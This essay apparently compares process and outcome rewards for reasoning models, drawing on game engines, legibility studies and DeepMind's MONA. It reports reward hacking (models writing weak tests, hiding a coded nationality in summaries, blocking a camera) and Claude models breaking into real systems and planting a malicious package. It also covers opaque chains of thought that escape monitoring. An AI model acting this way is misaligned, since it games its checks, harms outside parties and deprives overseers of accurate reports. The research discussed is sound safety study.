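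A judge that guesses between two responses will be right half the time, whereas a guess at a numerical answer is almost never right. Training on verdicts alone therefore reinforces a lot of bad reasoning. But in these figures, the researchers counted a critique as flawed if it had too little in common with a person's critique, so some of the flawed critiques may have contained sound points that the person didn't make.

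Wang and colleagues then added a reward for critiques that resembled the human ones, given only when the model's verdict was also right. Two judge models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, performed better with this reward than when trained on verdicts alone.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) found much the same with a different reward. One test case called for advertisements of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the response that people preferred. According to the human judge, the other response was too long and left out the product's name. o3 identified both faults, but o3-mini gave none of the human judge's reasons and instead praised the preferred response for its emoji and its claim to be under the limit.

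One reward for training judge models multiplies a score for the verdict, 1 or 0, by a score for how well the model's reasons match the human ones. Judges trained this way scored 87.1% and 82.0% on two standard tests, 3 and 7 points higher than judges trained on verdicts alone.

This is close to an approval label, and it helped. In backgammon, a master's opinion of a move is only a guess about what will win, and the results of play can prove it wrong. A preference judge instead has to predict what people prefer, so people's reasons are direct evidence about the answer, and the judge has little to gain from discovering better reasons that nobody holds.

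### Which step rewards resemble expert approval

In mathematics, the argument from games applies most directly to labels that reward a familiar method, such as a bonus for using x instead of k. Such a bonus can preserve a worse method for the same reason that the 1988 backgammon panel's bonus could.

Training can favour a less accurate method even if the model gets the familiarity bonus only for right answers. Suppose the reward is correctness multiplied by familiarity. An unfamiliar method that is right 90% of the time and scores 0.5 for familiarity gets an average reward of 0.45. A familiar method that is right only 70% of the time but scores 0.8 gets 0.56, so training favours it.

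Correctness labels are closer to the rules of a game than to its principles. A valid step is valid however strange it looks, so experts' taste in methods has little influence on carefully applied labels. In a proof, the goal is for every step to be valid, so a perfect correctness label and the outcome reward are equivalent.

For problems with a final answer, correctness labels can still penalise exploration, for reasons unrelated to human taste. Setlur and colleagues point out that a model may need to write trivial or even incorrect steps while it looks for a solution. R1-Zero's tendency to stop and reconsider is useful precisely when the previous step was wrong. A scorer that multiplies the scores of all the steps would give the whole attempt a lower score for that mistake, even if the model corrected it in the next line.

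The evidence from games is mostly encouraging for progress labels. TD-Gammon and AlphaGo Zero both got detailed guidance from calculation, and game results kept correcting the underlying estimates. Progress labels for language models have this advantage only if developers update the prover or keep rewarding final answers too. Otherwise, a fixed prover's blind spots can limit the model, much as those of a fixed panel of experts would.

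DeepSeek's experience matches Karpathy's separate warning that training will find the flaws in any learned imitation of a judge. This can happen with any of the three kinds of label, even if the original labels were perfect.

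## Reasoning that works but looks unfamiliar

Approval labels would do the most harm if language models had found good ways of reasoning that people don't recognise, as AlphaGo did with move 37. Models trained on results do write strange text. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought, and some other models write passages that nobody can follow. But the method behind such text may be ordinary, and a model could also describe a new method in plain English.

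### Wording and method

To find how many games a 64-player knockout tournament takes, most people add up the games in each round. A less obvious method is to notice that each game eliminates one player and 63 players must be eliminated, so there are 63 games.

| | Familiar method | Unfamiliar method |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | "The rounds have 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 games, which makes 63." | "Each game eliminates one player and 63 must go, so there are 63 games." |
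| Odd wording | "32 dann 16 8 4 2 1, sum 63 ok" | "1 Spiel = −1 player, 64→1, 63 ok" |

The elimination method is better because it gives 60 directly, while adding up the rounds for 61 players means working out who sits out each round. A teacher who expects to see the rounds might still mark down the elimination method. The half-German shorthand saves a few words but doesn't improve either method.

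Move 37 is comparable to reasoning that uses an unfamiliar method, not to reasoning in unfamiliar language. AlphaGo put its stone on an ordinary point of the board, so the commentators could see exactly what it had done, but not why. Engines output moves, which have no wording, so game results are evidence about what is lost by discouraging unfamiliar methods, but not about what is lost by asking for plain language.

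Research mathematics is the most promising place to look for unfamiliar methods in language models. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes how an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem in May 2026. The problem, which dates from 1946, is to find the most pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Because mathematicians had missed the solution for so long, the model presumably took a route they had not tried or had given up on too early.

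It is harder to tell how strange the reasoning was, because OpenAI released a summary of the chain of thought that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the model "is reasoning like a human would". If he is right, the model found something new by reasoning in fairly familiar ways.

### What it costs to stay in one language

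DeepSeek tested how plainer wording affected performance when it trained R1, the more readable successor to R1-Zero. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. If the target is English, a chain with 900 English words out of 1,000 receives a reward of 0.9.

This is a permanent bonus, like the one from the backgammon panel. Suppose a right answer earns 1, and a model that writes only in English is right 70% of the time. Its average reward is 1.70. Even if writing a tenth of its words in Chinese made the model more accurate, it would have to be right more than 80% of the time to get a higher average reward.

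The bonus has more influence on easy questions. If all sixteen answers to a question are right, their rewards differ only in the language score, and dividing by the group's standard deviation scales up even small differences. The model then gets as strong a push towards consistent English as it normally gets towards correct answers.

DeepSeek compared training with and without this reward on a model with 7 billion parameters. Language mixing increased during training without the reward but stayed under control with it. Mathematics scores were about the same in both runs, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. Mixing languages may have helped a little with code, or the extra reward may have made training focus less on correctness. A small difference between two runs could also be due to chance.

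R1 went through several other training stages, including one where it imitated thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning. It scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. Because of the extra training, this comparison is a poor measure of how much readability hurts performance, but it shows that a model can reason in a more human style without scoring lower on these problems.

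### Training solutions to be easy to check

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger drawback. The OpenAI team first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. The model became accurate, but it began to solve each question in several ways, and later in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct became slower and less accurate. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that they made nearly twice as many errors.

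To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game of two repeated steps between a strong model (the prover) and a much smaller one (the verifier).

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role it tries to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it tries to write incorrect ones that do.

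The verifier trains on the sneaky solutions in its next round, so it gradually learns to resist them. By the end, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could judge the original model's, and the prover was much more accurate than when it started. But it gained only half as much accuracy as the model trained purely on correctness, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the accuracies at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained purely on correctness.

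Part of the tax probably comes from the reward formula. The verifier scores a batch of solutions to the same problem, and the program subtracts the batch's average from each score. In the helpful role, a right solution that scores 0.8 above average earns +0.8, and a wrong one with the same score earns −0.8. Every solution at or below average earns −1, even if it is right. A correct but unconvincing solution can therefore earn less than a wrong one that scores slightly above average. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went less well.

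They warn that their measurement may be too pessimistic, because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its explanation. Kim and Lee separated the two by training one model to solve problems and a second, the translator, to rewrite each solution so that it was easy to check and kept the same answer. The solver's answers were right 57.0% of the time and the translator's 56.9%. A prover trained in roughly the original way reached only 22.3%, although Kim and Lee think that having no room to reason before writing its proof may have hurt its accuracy.

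The translations were not tested on people. A translator could also keep the solver's answer but replace its method, so the readable version may not show how the solver got there. Still, the result suggests that much of the tax comes from making a model reason in the same form it uses to present its solution.

Neither experiment reveals much about unfamiliar methods. Grade-school problems leave little room for them, and solving a problem several ways is a familiar kind of checking, even if it makes the answer long and confusing.

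### Whether illegible passages help

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) studied 14 reasoning models and found that training on results often made their reasoning hard for people and other models to follow. The Claude models were an exception. The reasoning became less legible on harder questions, but the final answers were readable even when the reasoning wasn't.

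In one of Jose's tests, a model had to answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning. Accuracy fell by 53%, so the illegible parts appear to contain something it needed. But when Jose sampled many answers to the same question, the less legible attempts were no more likely to be right. Deleting a passage removes any calculation it contains along with the odd wording, so the first test can't show that the wording itself helped. The second test suggests that the odd wording didn't help, at least not consistently.

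The loss of legibility can be modest. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training only for correctness lowered legibility, as scored by another model, by an average of 2.1 points from a high starting level.

### Correct answers from the wrong maze

It is hard to tell whether a chain of thought written in ordinary language is valid. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of the A* algorithm's search for a path, and the path itself. A* is a standard search algorithm that adds the distance already travelled to an estimate of the distance left and explores the cell with the lowest total.

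The record lists every cell the search considers. If the goal is at (3, 2) and the search has moved from (1, 1) to (2, 1), the entry for (2, 1) gives 1 step taken and an estimated |2 − 3| + |1 − 2| = 2 steps to go. A program can replay the record and reject it if it passes through a wall, skips a cell or leads to a different path from the one in the answer.

The researchers then shuffled the records so that each maze came with a search of a different maze. They trained new models on these mismatched records, keeping the correct path for each maze, and later trained both kinds of model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The table shows results on mazes of the same type as in training.

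| Mazes and search records in training | Correct paths, before and after reinforcement learning | Valid records among correct answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Without loops, no records | 10.0%, not tested after | None written |
| Without loops, correct records | 79.9%, 89.6% | 97.1%, 98.2% |
| Without loops, swapped records | 83.3%, 99.5% | 0%, 0% |
| Loops allowed, correct records | 56.2%, 89.1% | 81.1%, 43.4% |
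| Loops allowed, swapped records | 89.1%, 98.5% | 0%, 0% |

Models did much better when they wrote out a record of a search, even if the search was of the wrong maze. On mazes with loops, reinforcement learning made the model trained on correct records much more accurate, but the records it wrote became less valid. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only a small share of the training records between mazes, accuracy fell, but it recovered as the share approached 100%. They suggest that it matters more for the records to be consistent than to be meaningful.

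Writing extra text may help a model because it lets the model do more computation before it answers. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 experiment at New York University in which strings of dots could replace a chain of thought.

The swapped records contain no method for solving the maze in question, so they are not a counterpart to move 37. Whatever the model does to find the path happens inside the network. The main experiments were also limited to models with about 380 million parameters and one kind of puzzle. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they retrained an existing 8-billion-parameter model, but a long mathematical argument may depend much more on what its earlier lines contain.

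### Which steps affect the answer

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured this dependence in existing models. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately, and checked how much its confidence in its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps also changed. A step's score is the average size of the two changes in confidence.

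For example, suppose that changing a step lowers the model's confidence from 0.95 to 0.93 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.81 to 0.09 when they are not. The score is the average drop, (0.02 + 0.72) / 2 = 0.37. The model hardly needed this step when the earlier ones were intact, but could rely on it when they weren't. Testing only with the earlier steps intact would not have shown this.

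On the MATH problems, the share of steps that scored 0.005 or less was nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps left accuracy largely intact, whereas removing high-scoring steps quickly damaged it. After they retrained a smaller Nemotron model on shortened chains, its average MATH solution fell from 732 tokens to 488, and accuracy stayed at 88%. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but the token counts imply a third.)

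"Decorative" may be too strong for some of these steps. The model had to answer at once, so the test can miss a step that helps only through what the model writes next, such as a decision to try coordinates.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, instead sampled 50 continuations from each point in a solution and measured how often the model reached the same final answer as the original solution. When that answer is correct, this frequency is a progress label. In one geometry problem, the model stopped twice to check for a mistake. Checking the problem setup made no difference, but checking the coordinates of point A uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance of the correct answer from about 52% to 94%.

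Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, fewer than 2% of steps in the main test set were consequential. This doesn't conflict with Zhao and colleagues' figures, since they used a much lower threshold and measured a different effect. The remaining steps may still be useful, because a necessary calculation has no effect by this measure if the model would have made it anyway.

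### What a judge of sensible-looking steps would reward

Du and colleagues also asked other language models to pick out the consequential steps from the text. Larger judges did better, but the best scored only about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the labels. Training models specifically for the task helped mainly with wrong solutions. Of the 0.5% of steps that the better trained judges rated most important, 55–60% were consequential in solutions with wrong answers, compared with 8–16% in solutions with right answers.

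Blunders are evidently easier to spot than good ideas. This counts against using such judges for progress labels, but not necessarily for correctness labels, which only require the judge to find mistakes.

If a judge rewards steps for looking sensible, most of the reward will go to steps that barely affect the answer. Rewriting those steps to please the judge reduces accuracy only slightly. The danger is that the model will also change the few steps that matter. Suppose each approved step earns 0.01, a right answer earns 1, and the judge dislikes the check on point A. Dropping the check would add 0.01 to the model's reward but lower its expected reward for a right answer by about 0.42, so the model should keep the check. However, 42 approved steps that do nothing would earn as much as the check does. A small approval bonus may therefore encourage padding more than it suppresses good ideas.

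In the maze experiment, a judge who didn't check the search against the maze might approve every swapped record, because each looks like a proper search. A careful judge would reject them all, including those from the most accurate models. Neither verdict would help much in predicting whether the path was right.

### By-product or better method

Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the researchers behind the maze experiment, compares chains of thought to the mumbling people do to jog their memory. On this view, the words matter only because they make the right answer more likely to come next, and odd text doesn't indicate a better method. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from his group, argues against assuming that correct solutions come from readable or correct steps.

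Odd wording could also appear because the reward ignores it, much as AlphaGo's slack moves came from a reward that ignored the margin of victory. This is probably the best explanation for why models mix languages, since DeepSeek's language reward kept the text in one language with little loss in performance.

The evidence on illegible passages is less clear. A direct test would have to change the wording and the method separately. A researcher could take the first half of an odd chain of thought that led to a right answer and prepare three replacements for it: a plain translation that keeps every step, a plain start on the same problem by a familiar method, and filler of the same length. The original model would then finish each version many times. The test uses only the first half because a complete translation could reveal the answer.

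| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The original, the translation and the familiar start do equally well | The odd text is a by-product |
| The original does better than its translation | The odd wording itself helps |
| The original and its translation both beat the familiar start | The method is better |
| The filler does as well as the original | The useful calculation happens outside the text |

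A model may do worse with a translation only because it isn't used to plain text, so the researcher would also need to retrain copies of the model on each version. The problems would have to be hard enough to allow several routes to the answer.

A second experiment would test the rewards themselves with three training runs starting from the same model. One would add a bonus for plain wording, another would add an equal bonus for a familiar method, and the third would reward only results. The argument from games predicts that the run rewarded for a familiar method would fall further and further behind the results-only run, but it makes no prediction about plain wording. DeepSeek's comparison covers only wording. Nobody appears to have published the full experiment.

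### Models that write less of their reasoning down

Some reasoning may never become text. A model can do only a limited amount of calculation before it produces the next piece of text, and researchers call this limit its depth. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that models get around the limit by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back in, much as people do with a hard sum.

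In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved the performance of OpenAI's Astra model would also make the model reveal less of its thinking. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, identifies the technique as recurrent depth. In general, this means running information through the same layers of a network several times before writing anything, so that more of the calculation stays inside the network. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist said the company is committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable.

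If the report is right, Astra is evidence that a model can benefit from reasoning that nobody can read. The hidden reasoning may still follow a familiar method, since a network could internally either add up the rounds of a tournament or count eliminations. Outsiders can't easily investigate this because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw chains of thought.

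## Tasks without a final score, and the case for methods people can follow

In November 2026 a mathematician and an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. People could accept the result without reading the model's chain of thought because a computer had checked every step of the proof. Most work has no such check, so people may have nothing to judge an answer by except how the system reached it.

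### What games have and most work lacks

*AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes Go as a game with deterministic rules and a single reward at the end, for winning or losing. The rules determine the result exactly, so training doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of who won.

Games are easy to repeat. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, and a lost game used only electricity. The simulator is perfect, because a program that applies the rules of Go is playing real Go. Google DeepMind (2026) describes AlphaZero as a system for two-player games of perfect information, meaning that nothing about the position is hidden. AlphaZero's methods also harm nobody outside the game, even when it sacrifices a bishop to win.

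That last advantage is easy to overlook because the backgammon example doesn't show it. The program gave up points to earn a bonus for approved moves, but there was nothing wrong with the unapproved moves, since every legal move is acceptable in itself. Outside games, people may object to a method because it harms others, and the final result may not reflect that harm.

| Task | Exact result | Cheap repetition | Perfect simulator | Harmless means |
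|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess or Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machine-checked proof | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reducing a measured fault in a small language model | A score, which may miss part of the fault | Fairly cheap | Not needed: researchers can test the model itself | Mostly |
| Testing a computer network's defences | Usually | In a simulation | No | Only in a simulation |
| Judging research proposals | No | No | No | Mostly |
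| Treating patients | Partial and delayed | No | No | No |

### Proofs that a computer can check

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published by Understanding AI in November 2026, reports that Levent Alpöge found the Riemann proof with Claude, his employer Anthropic's model. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The Lean community certified it the next day. A 76,000-line version followed within the week, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed that version.

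A judge who rewarded familiar or elegant mathematics would have found little to reward in the proof's 17 million lines, but Lean accepts any step that follows from the earlier ones, however ugly. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original conjecture. After that, taste plays no part in deciding whether the proof is right.

A proof is a better target than a game in one respect, because it covers every case of the statement it proves. A game result tests only the moves the players happened to make, which is how KataGo's misjudgement of large rings survived millions of games.

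Outcome rewards suit famous open problems less well than Go in another respect. Every game of Go has a winner, so even a beginner gets useful results from playing itself. With an open problem, every attempt scores zero until one succeeds, so a near miss gets the same reward as nonsense. Human judgement can help a great deal at that stage. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Like the human games AlphaGo first learned from, his guidance pointed the search in a promising direction without setting the standard for success.

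The proof shows that people can accept a machine's result without approving of its method, as long as something else checks the work. It is not an experiment on rewards, because nobody trained a second Claude to prefer familiar mathematics and gave it the same problem.

Some AI research is also fairly close to a game. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents at Anthropic ten faults, including deception and flattery of the user, to reduce in small open models. Each fault had a measurement, so an agent could test an idea and compare scores. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

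This is the research task that most closely matches the argument from games. Experienced people had ideas about what would work, and systems that could test their own ideas against a score found better ones. But a flattery score is only a proxy for flattery, whereas checkmate is the actual goal of chess. If the test covers only some kinds of flattery, a method can remove those and leave the rest.

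### Judging research that nobody has done yet

Before anyone can measure a result, someone has to choose which project to run. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested language models on that choice with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human.

Sixty percent of 92 pairs is about 55. Someone tossing a coin would get at least that many right about one time in 25, and this was the best of several models, so it is uncertain whether the models have even a modest ability to choose. In a rerun that November, Sarah Wang found that newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, among the strongest available, scored near or below chance.

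The standard here is expert opinion, so a model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks, as in Tesauro's test on expert backgammon moves. Tesauro could test his networks' judgement directly by having them play games. To do the same for research proposals, someone would have to carry out both projects in each pair, perhaps over several years, and then decide which had been more useful. Rollouts, which supply progress labels for mathematical steps, are not feasible here.

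In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. The history of game engines would suggest roughly this gap. Training on results works best where results are plentiful and exact, so systems trained that way will tend to improve on those tasks first.

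It also limits premise 3 of the argument from games, the claim that systems avoid experts' errors by learning from results. Many open-ended tasks provide hardly any results to learn from. The choice is then between expert judgement and a substitute score, such as how often other researchers cite a paper, and the substitute may be worse.

### Supervising the process

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for judging a system's methods. They worked at Ought, a non-profit research organisation that was building an AI research assistant. They define a process-based system as one that breaks a task into steps people understand and supervises each step, while an outcome-based system optimises the final result without supervising the steps.

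Stuhlmüller and Byun give the James Webb Space Telescope as one example. Its engineers could not launch a thousand telescopes and keep the design that worked best. They expected the telescope to work because they understood the parts and the reasoning that connected them. Stuhlmüller and Byun thought long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research were similar, because nobody can wait for enough outcomes to train on.

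Their other main reason was safety. A powerful system trained on an outcome measure may learn to raise the measure without achieving the goal it stands for, and people may not notice if they can't follow its steps. They also worried about lock-in, arguing that it will be hard to switch back once outcome-based systems dominate.

None of this makes experts more reliable. If the approved method for a fifty-year forecast is wrong, a system trained to follow it will be wrong in the same way, and no one will find out for decades. The backgammon masters played enough games for a program to expose their mistake. Premises 1 and 2, that experts err and that systems trained to satisfy them inherit the errors, hold just as well for telescopes and policy as for games, but without a final score, the remedy available in games is missing.

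A partial remedy is to test the method on questions that resolve sooner. A way of reasoning about the next fifty years can also produce forecasts for the next six months, which can be checked soon. Developers could then reward the ways of reasoning that had worked, whether or not they looked sensible. This assumes that the same methods work well over both periods, which may not be true.

The preference for steps that people understand also conflicts with Sutton's *Bitter Lesson*. But Sutton's examples came from games, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers could tell quickly and easily whether a new system was better.

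### How MONA rewards a step

*MONA* (Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, turns the idea into a training method. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The learner is trained to maximize only the reward for its current step, but the overseer who rates that step may consider its consequences any distance into the future.

A two-step task from one of the paper's experiments shows the method most clearly. A language model reads a programming problem and writes tests for the solution. It then writes a program and is rewarded if the program passes the tests. But the model can make the second step easier by writing weak tests in the first.

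In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for its own reward and for the rewards that come after it. For step t, training maximizes

r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

where γ is the discount factor from reward shaping. MONA keeps only r(t), which includes the overseer's rating of the step, and drops everything after it. These invented figures show the difference when both methods receive the same ratings and γ is 1.

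| | Careful tests | Feeble tests |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's rating of the tests | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Chance that the program then passes them | 60% | 95% |
| Credit for writing these tests, ordinary training | 1.30 | 1.45 |
| Credit for writing these tests, MONA | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The overseer rates weak tests only slightly lower and doesn't know that the model is cheating. Ordinary training still favours weak tests because they make the later reward much easier to get. MONA doesn't use the later reward to train the step that wrote the tests. The model still learns to write programs that pass, since its second step is rewarded for passing.

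This makes MONA different from the step rewards used in most mathematical training, where a step can also earn credit for the rewards of later steps. A model trained that way may learn to set up an easy reward later.

Farquhar and colleagues ran three experiments. In the programming task, ordinary training led the model to write tests that were too easy, and more of its programs passed those tests but fewer were correct. MONA prevented this. In the second task, a model had to summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from its summary. The reward favoured decisions that matched a biased record. Ordinary training taught the model to hide a coded reference to the nationality in the summary, and MONA did not.

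The third experiment used a simple simulated grid. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera would end the attempt when it detected the box going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera's view with one box and then push in others for extra reward. The agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended.

These tasks are small and the researchers knew what the cheating would look like, so they are a fair test of the mechanism but provide little evidence about how often large models cheat this way.

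### What MONA gives up

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can perform worse than ordinary training where there is no cheating to prevent. The agent learns a plan of several steps only if the overseer sees the merit of each step in advance, because it can't learn from the plan's success.

Training with MONA could lead a program to reject a move as strong as move 37. Suppose the professional commentators of 2016 had been the overseers and had rated move 37 at 0.2 and a conventional move at 0.7. The program would keep choosing the conventional move even if move 37 won every game, because later results don't count towards the choice under MONA. The fixed bonus from the panel of 1988 backgammon masters was milder, because the program could still choose a play that was better by more than the bonus.

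According to premise 4, rewarding approved reasoning is like training an engine to satisfy experts. MONA fits this comparison more exactly than the step labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step* do. It also supports the conclusion that such rewards limit capable systems. Its designers accept this limit to rule out plans that people cannot foresee, some of which would be harmful.

How tight the limit is depends on the overseer. An overseer with access to AlphaGo's search would have rated move 37 highly, and the program would have learned to play it. But much of that search's foresight came from a value network trained on millions of finished games, and nobody has a comparable adviser for most work outside games. Developers could also let overseers revise their ratings after seeing the results. That would correct some honest mistakes, but it would also reward cheating again, because a plan that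 falsely scored well on the outcome measure would start to earn better ratings.

### When the means do harm

Four incidents in the summer of 2026 show what a final score can leave out. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, put a malicious package in a public software repository.

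The goal of the test was to break in, which would have been as harmless in a simulation as capturing a pawn. On a real network, the same commands could hurt people who had never agreed to take part, yet a score for reaching the target would be the same.

Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It did not find that the models had tried to conceal anything in these cases. The assessment did not compare different ways of rewarding the models, so the incidents can't show that rewards for results caused the behaviour or that step rewards would have stopped it.

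A careless judge of steps might not have helped, because it would probably have approved each command as good hacking if it had been told that everything was a simulation. The models' mistake was ignoring evidence, and a judge would have caught it only by checking what the models had reason to believe. That check is much closer to a correctness label than to a preference for familiar methods.

Anthropic had published a more hopeful result in May. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues (2026), tested ways to reduce misbehaviour in older Claude models. One test used fictional dilemmas in which the model could choose to act badly. The most direct remedy was to train the model on similar dilemmas. This improved its scores on the test, but it did no better in separate audits.

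Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, where the person had to act and the model only had to reason well about the situation. This training cut the model's misbehaviour to about zero on the test, in which the model itself faced fictional dilemmas. Training on stories in which AIs behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should act and why.

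Training KataGo on ring positions had a weakness similar to that of the direct remedy, since the engine still lost to slightly different rings. Reasons may generalize better because the same reason applies to many situations that look nothing alike.

This is evidence for teaching human reasons, but only where human judgement is part of the goal. Further games can correct a master's opinion on how to play a double four, because it is a guess about which play wins more points, but a person's objection to deceiving a patient is not a guess about a score. Premise 1 therefore has less force here, although people can be wrong about ethics and disagree about it. The experiments measured conduct, so they don't show whether teaching reasons would make a model better or worse at mathematics.

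### Graepel's reading of AlphaGo

Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's main developers, draws a different lesson from the same games. He argues in *Don't be fooled: LLMs don't reason* (MIT Technology Review, autumn 2026) that people have misunderstood move 37. 网易's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026) describes the article in detail.

Graepel credits AlphaGo's search for the move, which people usually describe as a flash of machine intuition. He points out that the policy network, AlphaGo's intuition, would never have chosen it. He compares the network to quick, effortless human thinking and the search to slow deliberation.

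Language models, in his view, have only the quick kind. A chain of thought lets the model go on predicting the next word for longer, but adds no separate mechanism to test what it writes. Graepel names three faults:

- The model keeps no open record of what it believes, how confident it is and which questions remain.
- What it knows and how it reasons are tangled together in the same network weights.
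- The explanation it gives may be a story made up afterwards, while the answer came by another route.

He wants a system modelled on AlphaGo's tree of variations. It would record which claims it had confirmed, doubted or ruled out, and update that record with each step of reasoning. A separate judge would score each step by how much uncertainty it removed and accept a new belief only if the evidence supported it. Language models could still propose the steps and operate the tools.

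Graepel also has a commercial interest in this idea, having left Google DeepMind to found Metis Reasoning, a company built on it. Constantin (2026), in *Metis Reasoning*, quotes the company's claim in its white paper that there are problems "that no amount of scaling can solve". His interest is a reason to ask for results, though not to dismiss the argument, and the article describes a design rather than an experiment.

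Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, praised the article and added that real reasoning has to involve search. The Go results give that claim some support, since AlphaGo Zero was far weaker when it played without search.

The Riemann proof, which came several weeks later, is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models don't reason, unless "reasoning" means something narrower than finding a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for more than a century. R1-Zero learned to back up and try other approaches within its chain of thought, which is an informal kind of search. The Riemann case supports Graepel's proposal more than his diagnosis, because Lean is the kind of independent judge he asks for.

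Inspectability is the weaker point. People could read AlphaGo's search tree, but the numbers in it came from neural networks. A professional who read the whole tree would have learned that AlphaGo rated move 37 as a good move, but not why. An explicit record makes mistaken beliefs easier to find but doesn't prevent them. KataGo builds the same sort of tree and still misjudged the rings of stones.

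### A reward for removing uncertainty

Graepel's scoring rule can be made precise with entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If the possible explanations have probabilities p, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Suppose a machine has broken down and there are four equally likely causes, so H is 2 bits. A test that rules out two of them leaves 1 bit, so that step earns a reward of 1. A second test that leaves only one cause earns another 1. The rewards always add up to the starting uncertainty minus the final uncertainty, so a system gets no net reward for raising its uncertainty and then lowering it again, just as the repaired bicycle reward gave nothing for going back and forth.

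But the total does depend on where the system finishes. An engineer who misreads a meter and becomes certain of the wrong cause also removes 2 bits of uncertainty. The approach therefore depends on the judge that decides whether the evidence supports a belief.

Rewarding each step for reducing uncertainty also penalizes honest corrections. Suppose the system is 90% sure of one of two causes, then finds a flaw in its main evidence that returns the odds to even. Its uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so this valuable step scores −0.53. A learner that counts later rewards can recover the loss when it finds the true cause. One trained step by step, as in MONA, would learn to ignore the flaw unless the judge also gave credit for finding it.

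Graepel's design avoids premise 4 of the numbered argument as long as the judge looks at evidence and ignores whether a step seems familiar. A strange line of reasoning that settles the question would then score as well as a textbook one. In Go, the results of finished games corrected the value estimates. According to 网易's summary, Graepel grants that the open world is harder, because the situation is only partly known and the effects of actions may be random or unknown. A judge there will often have nothing more reliable than expert opinion to learn from, in which case its scores will reproduce the experts' errors.

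### Rewarding results and asking for an explanation separately

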